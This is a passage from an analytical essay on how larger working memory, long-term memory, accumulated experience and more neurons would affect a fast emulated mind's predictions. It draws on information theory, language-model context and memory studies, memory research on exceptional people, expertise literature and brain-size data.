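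Some relationships can't be detected if even one factor is left out. Suppose a lamp has four switches, and flipping any of them turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. An observer who doesn't know this tracks only three of the switches. For every setting of those three, the lamp is on half the time, so the best forecast is 50%, which scores 1 bit. An observer who tracks all four can learn to predict the lamp perfectly, which scores 0 bits. Room in working memory for a second and third switch doesn't improve the forecast unless there is also room for the fourth.

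But once a person knows the rule, one place in working memory is enough, because they can go through the switches one by one and remember only whether the lamp should be on or off so far. Paper helps with finding the rule too. If the four switches that matter are among 100, there are about 3.9 million groups of four to test. At one group per minute, this takes seven and a half years, but a mind running a million times faster could do it in about four minutes of outside time, with only a human working memory and a very large notebook. It would first need to suspect that groups of four were worth testing, whereas a mind that could see all four switches at once might notice the pattern without looking for it.

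It is unclear how often human affairs work like the lamp. If combinations of many factors strongly affected the children in the Fragile Families Challenge, the teams' elaborate methods did not find them in a few thousand cases.

### How much of the past a predictor needs

Working memory also limits how much of the recent past a mind can consider together. A mathematical result shows that for some processes a short stretch is enough. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, compare the best possible predictor, which has access to the entire past, with one that uses only the last ℓ observations. Let I be the number of bits of information that the past and future share. Then

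average extra error ≤ I ÷ ℓ

The extra error is the difference between the two predictors' log scores for each observation. A predictor needs at most I/ε observations to keep the average extra error below ε bits.

The proof uses the fact that if a predictor makes a worse forecast because it has lost part of the past, the next observation contains information about the lost part. That observation is now in the window, where it can improve later forecasts. The past contains only I bits of information about the future, so over any ℓ observations the extra errors add up to no more than I bits on average.

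A hidden Markov model is a process that moves between a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for what an observer sees. Past observations help predict future ones only by indicating which state the process is in now. With 1,024 states, that is at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of information. A predictor therefore needs at most 100 recent observations to keep its average extra error to 0.1 bits, and at most 1,000 to keep it to 0.01 bits. This holds even if the event that put the process into its present state happened long ago.

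Predicting the next item in a repeating sequence often takes far fewer recent observations than the sequence contains. Suppose a machine prints the same random sequence of 1,024 binary digits over and over. Any 20 digits in a row almost always occur at only one place in the sequence, so a person who knows the sequence can look at the last 20 and predict the next with near certainty. But that person must have all 1,024 digits in long-term memory or on paper.

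A predictor can do well on average and still fail badly on rare occasions. One that matches the best possible forecast 99 times out of 100, and does 10 bits worse on the remaining one, has an average extra error of only 0.1 bits. Doing 10 bits worse means giving what happened about a thousandth of the probability that the best predictor gave it. A forecaster might do well on thousands of quiet days and fail on the one day when a forgotten treaty draws a country into a war. Sharan and colleagues think that average error is a poor measure for tasks such as understanding a story, where no short passage contains the main message. They suggest scoring predictors at selected moments, or giving more credit for predicting uncommon observations.

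The result also assumes that the predictor knows what usually follows each possible window. If every observation is a 0 or a 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different windows of 100 observations. A predictor that learns by counting what followed each window would need at least roughly that many observations, and for a window of 1,000 the number has 302 digits. Sharan and colleagues show that for some hidden Markov models no practical method can avoid exponential growth of this kind, assuming certain well-studied computing problems are as hard as most experts believe. With unlimited computing, the data needed grows only with the square of the number of states, which is about a million for 1,024 states. For such processes, a mind with a short memory would gain more from extra computing power than from a longer window.

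A person's working memory holds chunks, and one chunk may summarize many observations, so the formula can't be applied to it directly. If each place held a single observation, four places would guarantee an average extra error below 2.5 bits for the process with 1,024 states. That guarantee is useless for yes-or-no events, because always guessing 50% never gives an extra error above 1 bit. Forty places would guarantee less than 0.25 bits, and 400 less than 0.025, so the second tenfold increase lowers the limit by much less than the first. The guarantee also assumes that I, the information shared by past and future, is fixed, but in ordinary language it seems to keep growing as the text gets longer.

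### Language models with longer contexts

A language model's context window is the text it can use to predict the next token. It is the closest thing AI systems have to an adjustable working memory, although it holds thousands of words exactly as written, while a person's working memory holds a few chunks. Researchers can change the context's length and measure the log score without changing anything else about the model.

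Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the prediction error of four language models changed with the length of the context. In web pages and Wikipedia articles, the error kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest they tested. In poems, it seemed to level off. Claude Shannon had interpreted his experiments with human guessers as showing that the benefit of more context levelled off at around 100 characters. With more context, the models could predict a growing share of tokens almost with certainty, which accounted for part of the improvement. The rest came from small gains on other tokens. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits these measurements with a theory in which the gains eventually run out. The theory matches most of the data well, but for two of the models the error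 was still falling over the last fivefold increase in context.

The size of the gains follows a fairly simple rule. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the assumption that

error above the eventual minimum ∝ n^(−γ)

where n is the number of tokens in the context. They estimated γ at about 0.33 for simple children's stories and 0.27 for Wikipedia articles. At those rates, ten times as much context removes about half of the remaining avoidable error, and doubling the context removes about a fifth. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the rule to fairly short contexts, however, and Scheibner and colleagues found that the decline over long ones is much slower than short contexts would suggest. The next tenfold increase therefore probably brings less than the last.

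A model also has to learn how to use the extra text. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) separates the error that comes from missing context from the error that a model makes with the context it has. A longer window reduces the error from missing context, but it also gives the model more to learn. Words far apart are only weakly related, and a model trained on too little text can't tell their relationship from chance. If the strength of the relationship falls with distance as n^(−β), Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that

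usable context ∝ (amount of training text)^(1 ÷ 2β)

If β were 1, for example, a model would need 100 times as much training text to make use of a context ten times longer. That requirement grows far more slowly than it does for a predictor that learns by counting, which needs exponentially more text as the context gets longer. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that deep networks do better because they quickly learn the structure within a passage. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model themselves, it soon got close to its final accuracy on short contexts but improved much more slowly on long ones.

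Trained models also use long contexts unevenly. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. Most of the models did less than half as well with 32,000 tokens as with a short text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99% to 70%. In another 2025 study, the software company Chroma tested 18 models and found that longer inputs made them less reliable even at simple tasks, such as copying a string of repeated words in which one word was different. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. But the studies show that a model can have a sentence in its context window and still fail to find it or see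 why it matters.

### Can a small working memory be an advantage?

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that a small working memory helps people notice which things go together. Suppose the true correlation between two quantities is 0.5, and a person judges it from a few cases. Slightly more than half of such small samples show a correlation stronger than the true one, and the effect is largest in the smallest samples. In a 2000 paper, Kareev proposed that a limit of about seven items therefore exaggerates real correlations and makes them easier to detect early.

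He had some experimental support. In 1997, Kareev, Iris Lieberman and Miri Lev had students predict which of two marks was on the coin inside a coloured envelope. The envelope's colour was a partly reliable clue. Students who repeated back fewer digits in a memory test predicted better.

The statistical objection is that correlations also appear in small samples where none exist. In 2005, Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson argued that the advantage of small samples disappears once you count these false alarms along with the successes. Richard Anderson and colleagues used simulations to show that the advantage depends on how strong a correlation a person has to see before believing it is real. The following calculation compares a person who remembers 7 cases with one who remembers 28, when the variables follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

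| Cases remembered | Correlation required | Detects a true correlation of 0.5 | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 54% | 13% |
| 28 | 0.5 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 28% | 4% |
| 28 | 0.7 | 6% | Almost never |
| 28 | 0.33 | 86% | 4% |

If both people require a correlation of 0.7, the one with the smaller memory detects the real relationship almost five times as often. But if the one with the larger memory accepts a correlation of 0.33, this person has as few false alarms as the other has at 0.7 and detects the relationship three times as often. Kareev replied that the small-sample effect does hold. This is true for someone with a fixed, strict standard, but a mind that adjusts its standard to the number of cases can only gain from remembering more of them.

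In 2006, Wolfgang Gaissmaier, Lael Schooler and Jörg Rieskamp offered another explanation of the envelope experiment, which is that people with less memory may be more likely to give the same answer every time. If a red envelope contains an X 75% of the time, a person who always says X for red is right 75% of the time. Many people instead say X for red about 75% of the time, perhaps because they are looking for a pattern, and are right only 62.5% of the time. In two experiments, people with smaller memories did better at first, but those with larger ones did better after the relationship changed. This result appeared only among the men, so it needs confirmation, but it suggests that a larger working memory can lead a mind to see patterns in noise. A mind with better judgement could correct this fault and keep the extra memory.

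### Why capacity may not be storage

Many psychologists think that differences in working memory between people have at least as much to do with control of attention as with storage size, but these comparisons treat working memory as a container that could be made larger. Price, Catrambone and Engle broadly define working-memory capacity as "the capacity for controlled processing". They give the example of a shopper deciding whether a piece of furniture will fit at home, who has to keep the room in mind while mentally moving the furniture around in it.

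In a 2001 experiment by Andrew Conway, Nelson Cowan and Michael Bunting, people repeated the words they heard in one ear and ignored a voice in the other, which included their name. About 65% of those with low working-memory capacity noticed their name, compared with 20% of those with high capacity. In 2005, Edward Vogel and colleagues asked people to remember some coloured bars and ignore others, while measuring a brain signal that grows with the number of items a person is holding in memory. People with low capacity stored many of the irrelevant bars. They appeared to have less capacity partly because they used some of it on irrelevant items.

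This evidence concerns differences between people, which may have a different cause from the limit everyone shares. Even people who are very good at ignoring distractions don't hold 40 items in working memory. Small storage could also cause distraction rather than result from it, if people who can hold fewer items are worse at remembering what to ignore. Storage and control probably both matter, and a mind with more storage but no better control might fill the extra space with distractions.

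Attempts to enlarge working memory by practice have mostly disappointed. In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who trained for a few weeks on a demanding memory task improved on tests of reasoning. The trainees watched a series of positions while listening to a series of letters, and indicated when either matched the one a set number of steps earlier. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on such training. People got better at memory tasks like those they had practised, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when compared with groups that had also done some kind of training.

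In an extreme case from 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student for more than 230 hours to repeat back lists of digits, and his limit rose from 7 to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times, such as a fast time for a mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six. He had used long-term memory to pack more digits into each chunk, but he could probably hold no more chunks than before. This fits Cowan's view, described in the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, that working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory.

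These findings make it hard to say what an engineer should change in an emulated brain to enlarge its working memory. The computer's memory holds the state of every simulated neuron and connection. Doubling it would leave space to spare, but the same neurons would interact in the same way, and the emulated person would still lose track after a few items. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* suggests that capacity may depend on the structure of the brain's networks, which would make enlarging it more a matter of software than of hardware. Nobody yet knows which connections to alter. The emulated person could still use the spare computer memory as a notebook and search it at the speed of thought. No entry would ever be lost, but the person would have to bring each one back into the same three or four places in working memory to think about it.

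## What would a larger long-term memory add?

An emulated person with a perfect notebook would in effect have unlimited long-term memory. The notebook could hold every election result, share price and weather report on record. How much it improved the person's forecasts would depend on how much of the past helps predict the future, and for many processes only a small part does.

### How much of the past is useful

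Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the number of bits that the past of a process carries about its future:

predictive information = S(past) + S(future) − S(past and future together)

Here S is the average number of bits it takes to write the data down as briefly as possible. A thousand tosses of a fair coin take 1,000 bits, the next thousand take another 1,000, and both together take 2,000, so the past tosses carry no information about the future ones. For a light that switches on and off every second, one bit (whether it began on or off) describes the past, the future or both. The past therefore carries one bit of information about the future, which is enough to predict it completely.

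In a noisy process, the length of the description grows almost in proportion to the record. The proportional part cancels out of the formula, because past noise can't be used to predict future noise. Only the remainder helps with prediction, and it always grows more slowly than the record, so the useful fraction of the description shrinks towards zero as the record lengthens. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns. It holds even for a mind with unlimited time to use what it has learned.

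Simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, illustrate three ways predictive information can grow. In one chain, each magnet affected only its neighbours, always with the same strength. Once an observer had seen the most recent magnet, earlier ones added nothing useful about the next, so predictive information stayed bounded. *Memory Prediction Excess* (Jiang, 2026) proves a related result about the chance of guessing the next state correctly. Remembering more never lowers that chance if the memory is used ideally. But when the next state depends only on the last five, for example, the chance stops rising once the memory covers those five.

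In another chain, the strength of the effect changed every 400,000 magnets, so the observer had a number to learn, and a longer record gave a better estimate of it. Here predictive information grew logarithmically. For a process with K unknown parameters and N observations, it is roughly

(K ÷ 2) × log₂ N bits

As with random sampling, a record a million times longer usually makes each parameter estimate about 1,000 times more precise, which adds about ten binary digits per parameter. With 10 parameters, the longer record adds about 100 bits in all (5 × log₂ 1,000,000).

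Those 100 bits are spread over the entire future, so each forecast gains very little. Bialek and colleagues show that the extra error on the next observation equals the rate at which predictive information grows, which for 10 parameters is about 7.2 ÷ N bits. After 1,000 observations that is 0.007 bits, and even a billion more observations could improve a forecast by at most that much. The mind also doesn't need much memory. In simple cases, such as fitting a straight line, it can keep a few running totals and discard the record.

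In the last chain, every magnet affected every other, with many different strengths that tended to weaken with distance. Longer records kept revealing fainter effects, and predictive information grew as a power of the record's length. The table compares the three kinds of growth, using the simplest formula for each and leaving out constants.

| Growth | Example | Useful bits in 1,000 observations | Useful bits in a billion |
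|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A process with 1,024 hidden states | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Logarithmic | 10 unknown parameters | 50 | 150 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | An early guess for language | 32 | 32,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.8 | A later estimate for language | 250 | 16 million |

A mind has a reason to keep enlarging its memory only if the power law holds. Even then, with an exponent of 0.8, the useful share of the record falls to about a sixteenth as the record grows a millionfold.

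### Why language rewards a large memory

The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg proposed the exponent of 0.5 in 1990, after re-examining Shannon's experiments with human guessers, which covered only about 100 characters of context. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) reports a later estimate of about 0.8, obtained by running a compression program on collections of about a billion words. This estimate hardly differs between languages.

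Dębowski also describes a toy language that grows in this way. Each statement reports one yes-or-no fact from an endless list. A few facts come up constantly and most come up rarely, much as a few words make up most of any text. Nobody can predict a fact the first time it appears, so every reader loses one bit on it. A reader who remembers the fact predicts it perfectly from then on, while one who forgets it loses another bit each time. If the exponent is 0.8, reading a million times as much makes the next statement 16 times less likely to contain an unfamiliar fact. The facts have no deeper pattern, so all of this improvement comes from memorizing them.

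Real language models improve with more text in a similar way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data or computation grows. For training text it usually has the form

error above the eventual minimum ∝ (amount of text)^(−a)

The toy language with an exponent of 0.8 would give a = 0.2, while a well-known set of measurements from 2020 gave a = 0.095. A million times more text would leave 6% of the avoidable error if a is 0.2 and 27% if a is 0.095. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated a from two properties of the text: how quickly extra context stops helping and how quickly the links between words fade with distance. Their prediction closely matched the learning curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia.

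It is less clear that the history of elections or wars works like this. Historical records contain a great many facts, but a fact about an old government may never become relevant again.

### People against language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and language models predict the next token of ordinary web pages. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses in total, seeing the right answer after each one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

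Part of the gap arose because tokens are often odd fragments of words, and it narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely to be the real one, and their answers implied a worse log score than a small version of GPT-2 achieved. But some people found the scoring confusing, and participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, so poor calibration probably explains some of the difference.

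The small model won with less storage than a person could fill in a century. Its 125 million parameters, at 16 bits each, take up two billion bits, while a person learning for twelve hours a day at Landauer's rate would retain about three billion. But the model uses all of its storage for predicting text, and a person also has to remember faces, streets and how to cook. Shlegeris and colleagues add that predicting well requires a probability for every plausible continuation, whereas writing well requires only one good one.

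For larger models, memory is a more convincing explanation. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes a reversal in how well language models predict reading times. People read predictable words faster, and until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Since then, models that predict text better have predicted reading times worse. The newest models predict many words much more easily than human readers do, and Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' superhuman long-term and short-term memory.

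The evidence for long-term memory includes proper names. Anyone who remembers that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo can easily complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". In an analysis of reading times, models predicted such names much better than people did, and the gap was wider for larger models. Models trained on less text match readers better. Training on some biology or physics textbooks helped a model match specialist readers, but too many made the match worse. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorize some passages after only a few exposures.

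Some of the evidence on short-term memory comes from repeated passages. When a passage appears a second time, language models predict its words with near certainty, but people do not. People also struggle with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", in which they have to remember three nouns before reaching any of the verbs. Making it harder for a model to use earlier words often brings its predictions closer to human reading times.

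Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence "observational and preliminary". Most of it comes from people reading ordinary articles, and nobody varied what those people remembered. A smaller training set also changes a model in many ways besides removing facts. Oh and Linzen propose testing whether readers know a fact and then timing them as they read it.

### Adding memory and little else

Researchers can approximate the thought experiment more closely by giving a language model more long-term memory while barely changing its computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model a table in which it looks up stored information about short runs of recent tokens. As they enlarged the table from about 260,000 entries to 10 million, the prediction error kept falling as a power law, with no increase in computation per token.

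They also asked how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between the table and the parts of the model that calculate. Moving 20% to 25% of the spare parameters into the table improved predictions the most, but only by about 0.02 bits per token. Moving most of the spare parameters made predictions worse, because a stored answer cannot adapt to a new combination of circumstances.

The table improved reasoning as well as knowledge. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it raised scores by 3.4 points on a broad test of knowledge and by 5 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that without the table, the model used its first few layers to work out things like which person a name refers to. Looking these up left more layers for the rest of the problem. A person who has memorized the multiplication table has a similar advantage in algebra.

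Extra memory helps most with rare facts. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) tested models on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. For the elements that appeared least often in the training text, a model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time. Adding a large bank of memory parameters, from which the model fetched a small block relevant to each question, raised this to 83%. Each block in the bank changes only when the model trains on related text, whereas ordinary training adjusts the same parameters for every subject, so new material can overwrite a rare fact. But the returns diminish here too. For a smaller model, quadrupling the size of the bank raised the average score on knowledge tests only from 39.1% to 40.1%.

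Memory can also partly replace training. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), a model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and 128 billion memory parameters came close to Meta's Llama 7B on factual questions, although Llama had trained on twice as much text and used ten times as much computing.

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested models that look up similar passages in a large store of text while predicting the next word. The models did well when recognizing a familiar pattern was enough, but badly when they had to combine several facts into a new one. They often failed even when the experimenters ensured that they retrieved the right information. Similarly, a forecaster who remembers every treaty still has to work out which ones will matter in a crisis. These results fit with the gain in reasoning that Cheng and colleagues found, because their model learned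 to use its table during training and could use the computation it saved for other things.

### People with exceptional memories

The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Solomon Shereshevsky for almost thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could recall long lists of words or numbers many years after hearing them once. He turned each item into a vivid image and often placed the images along a street he knew. Luria once gave him a table whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorized it with great effort and did not notice the pattern, which would have let him predict the next row and left him far less to remember. He also had trouble recognizing faces, because they seemed to him to change so much from one moment to the next. His case shows that someone can have an exceptional memory without a strong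 grasp of patterns, but a single case told by an admiring observer cannot establish that a strong memory makes people worse at grasping them.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. In 2012 Aurora LePort and colleagues tested 11 of them and found they did no better than other people on many standard laboratory memory tests. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found they were about as likely as anyone else to form false memories, for example by accepting misleading details about events they had seen in photographs. These studies did not test forecasting, but they suggest that a mind can store far more about its own life without becoming better at learning other things.

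Trained memorizers show even more clearly that the benefit can be narrow. The runner who learned to repeat 79 digits could still remember only about six letters. Chao Lu recited 67,890 decimal places of pi in 2005, but Yi Hu, Anders Ericsson and colleagues later found that his span for digits read aloud was ordinary. Memorizing those decimal places would not have helped him predict the next one, which a short computer program can calculate.

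Enlarging the memory of an emulated brain could avoid some of these drawbacks. The human cases involve unusual habits or years of practice at one task, and the extra memory holds mostly personal events or arbitrary lists. A mind that used the extra memory for economic history might benefit more, provided it also looked for patterns.

### When forgetting helps

Old information becomes less useful as the world changes. In 1991, the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler examined how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, in speech to children and in one person's email. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and this decline resembled the way human memories fade. Anderson and Schooler argued that memories become harder to recall roughly as they become less likely to be needed.

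Forgetting can improve a simple judgement, such as an estimate based on polls. Suppose a forecaster wants to use weekly polls to estimate a candidate's current support. True support moves at random by about one percentage point a week, and each poll has a typical error of four points.

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Use only the latest poll | 4.0 points |
| Average the last 7 polls | 2.0 points |
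| Average the last 52 polls | 4.1 points |
| Use all past polls, giving older ones steadily less weight | 1.9 points |

Averaging a whole year of polls predicts slightly worse than using only the latest. A plain average works best when it covers seven weeks. Remembering every poll and weighting each one correctly improves on that by only about a sixth of a point. More memory therefore adds little for a mind that can tell how stale its information is, and a mind that can't tell does better if it forgets older information.

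Not knowing something can also help a person guess correctly. The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer asked students in Chicago and Munich whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans chose San Diego, the right answer at the time, and so did all of the Germans. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio and could infer from that that it was smaller. In 2005, Schooler and Ralph Hertwig simulated a memory that made this kind of inference to compare German cities. It did best with a moderate rate of forgetting, because a memory that recognizes every city can't use recognition to choose between them.

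A mind with perfect memory could instead count how often it had read about each city, and these counts would contain more information than recognition alone. The rule also goes out of date. San Antonio has since overtaken San Diego in population, so a person who relied on fame might now get the answer wrong.

### What would thousands of years of experience teach?

A mind running a million times faster than ours, with enough memory to keep all its experience, could accumulate 2,700 subjective years of experience in a day. The track record of human experts suggests that the value of those years would depend on the field. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list that the psychologist James Shanteau compiled in 1992 from research on professional judgement. In that list, weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots, accountants and insurance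 analysts perform well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts, clinical psychologists, parole officers and court judges perform badly. Shanteau noted that weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly, use the same criteria each time, and soon learn whether they were right.

Kahneman and Klein, who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, reached a similar conclusion in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They concluded that the field must have high validity, meaning stable links between the cues an expert can observe and later events, and that the expert must have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Anaesthetists usually find out quickly whether they have misjudged a patient, while radiologists often never find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

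Klein gives an example of this kind of learning. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The real fire was in a basement that he did not know about. He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was unusual, and his experience helped because fires behave in much the same way from year to year.

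A mind needs many cases to find a weak link between a cue and an outcome. Suppose a cue correctly predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur 80% of the time. A mind needs about 15 cases to have an 80% chance of recognizing that the cue is useful, with a 5% risk of mistaking a useless cue for a useful one. If the cue is right only 55% of the time, the mind needs about 600 cases. Someone who sees one case a day would have enough in under two years, but someone who sees one national election every four years would need about 2,400 years, and the electorate would have changed many times by then.

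Research on practice supports the same conclusion. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of 88 studies of deliberate practice, which is structured activity designed to improve performance. Differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's performance in games and about a fifth in music and sports. The share was around 5% in education and about 1% or less in the professions. Practice also mattered more for predictable activities, such as running, than for unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

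Those percentages measure how much of the difference between people is associated with practice, not how much one person would gain from a thousand times more of it. There were also few studies of professions, and people often had to estimate their hours of practice from memory. Ericsson objected that many of the studies had counted activities that didn't meet his definition of deliberate practice. Excluding those activities might raise the low figures, but feedback would still be necessary.

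A fast mind could supply its own feedback in some fields. In chess or mathematics, it could set itself problems and check the answers for thousands of subjective years. In politics, it could practise on the past by reading about a country up to some date, forecasting what came next and then checking the forecast. A large long-term memory would help here, because the mind could compare more cases than any single historian knows well. If 150 countries each vote once every four years, they produce 600 elections in 16 years. But a cue that weakly predicts results in Norway may not do so in Nigeria, and if the mind has to learn each country separately, it gets only one case every four years.

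## Would more neurons and denser connections predict better?

A bigger brain might learn more from each election, even though elections would be no more frequent. Nobody has measured how extra neurons or denser connections affect a person's forecasts. Biologists have compared animals' brains with their behaviour and people's brains with their intelligence test scores, and AI researchers have plotted language models' prediction error against their size.

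### Counting neurons across species

Brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons. In most mammals, species with larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart, while in primates neuron size hardly increases with brain size. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one would weigh 45 kilograms instead of 1.4. The cortex, the folded outer layer that supports reasoning and planning, shows the same difference. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports 1.7 billion neurons in a young giraffe's 390-gram cortex. A gorilla's cortex weighs about the same but has an estimated 8.9 billion.

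| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.5 kg | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion |
| Giraffe | 0.5 kg | 1.7 billion |

The whale's figure is recent and conflicts with an older one. Researchers who counted neurons in samples of thin slices had estimated 12.8 billion for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, ground half a brain into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted them in samples of the liquid. They think the older studies sampled too little tissue. Their count comes from one side of one animal's brain,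 but it agrees with what they expected from using the same method on the whale's hoofed relatives.

The neurons' location also matters. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* suggests that abilities elephants share with great apes, such as cooperating and recognizing themselves in mirrors, may depend on the smaller number of neurons in the cortex.

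The ranking in the table fits most people's idea of which animals are clever, but it can't show that the neurons are responsible. These species also differ in their bodies, social lives and brain wiring, and there are few of them to compare. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence ambiguous even for primates, the most studied group.

### Bigger brains by breeding and by gene transfer

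Experiments can give stronger evidence about cause. Researchers bred guppies for five generations, selecting some lines for brains that were large for their bodies and others for small ones. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, found that females from the large-brained lines had brains 15.4% heavier than those from the small-brained lines, with 11.9% more neurons. In earlier tests, fish from the large-brained lines had been better at learning mazes, telling numbers apart and avoiding predators, although their eyesight was no sharper.

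Since the breeders decided which fish reproduced, diet or upbringing is an unlikely explanation. But selecting for brain size also selects any other genes that go with it, so the extra neurons may not be what helped. The advantage also doesn't appear in every test. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that, among 96 females from the seventh generation, brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning when the rewarded choice kept switching. A study of laboratory mice also failed to find that animals with more neurons performed better.

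Geneticists have made more specific changes by giving animals genes that only humans have. Mice with one of these genes, ARHGAP11B, grew a larger cortex with more neurons in its upper layers and had greater cognitive abilities, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* (Schmidt and Polleux, 2022) reports that another, SRGAP2C, changed the wiring of the cortex in mice and seemed to improve their learning. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, monkeys with SRGAP2C had more densely packed synapses (the contacts between neurons) and used their hands more flexibly.

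These experiments are the best evidence that extra hardware can improve a brain. But in the monkeys, SRGAP2C also slowed the maturing of synapses, which may have given the animals longer to learn. None of the experiments came close to doubling the brain, let alone enlarging it a thousandfold, and finding a shortcut through a maze is very different from forecasting an election.

### Brain size and test scores in people

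People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) had reported 0.51, and estimates have tended to shrink since. Repeating the 2022 analysis with many different choices of studies and methods gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

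A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 points higher. Brain size may not cause even that small difference. Yudkowsky points out that childhood nutrition and parasites could affect both brain growth and test scores. Men's brains are also larger than women's on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that the sexes differ little or not at all in mean intelligence.

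One way to avoid such confounding is to use genetic variants as a natural experiment. Which variants a child inherits from its parents is largely random, so a variant that enlarges part of the brain acts a little like a treatment in a randomized trial. Using this method, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, concluded that a larger surface area in one part of the frontal cortex causes higher intelligence. The conclusion holds only if the variants don't affect intelligence in any other way, which is hard to establish for genes that are active all over the brain.

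### Denser or sparser connections?

Two studies from 2018 seem to give opposite answers about connection density. In *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018) used MRI to estimate how densely the branches of neurons fill the cortex and how much they spread in different directions. They compared these estimates with scores on a test of completing visual patterns. Higher scorers tended to have lower density, with correlations of −0.13 in a sample of 259 people and −0.10 in another of 498. Their branches also tended to spread less (−0.21 and −0.15). Higher scorers tended to have larger cortexes and, on this evidence, sparser wiring.

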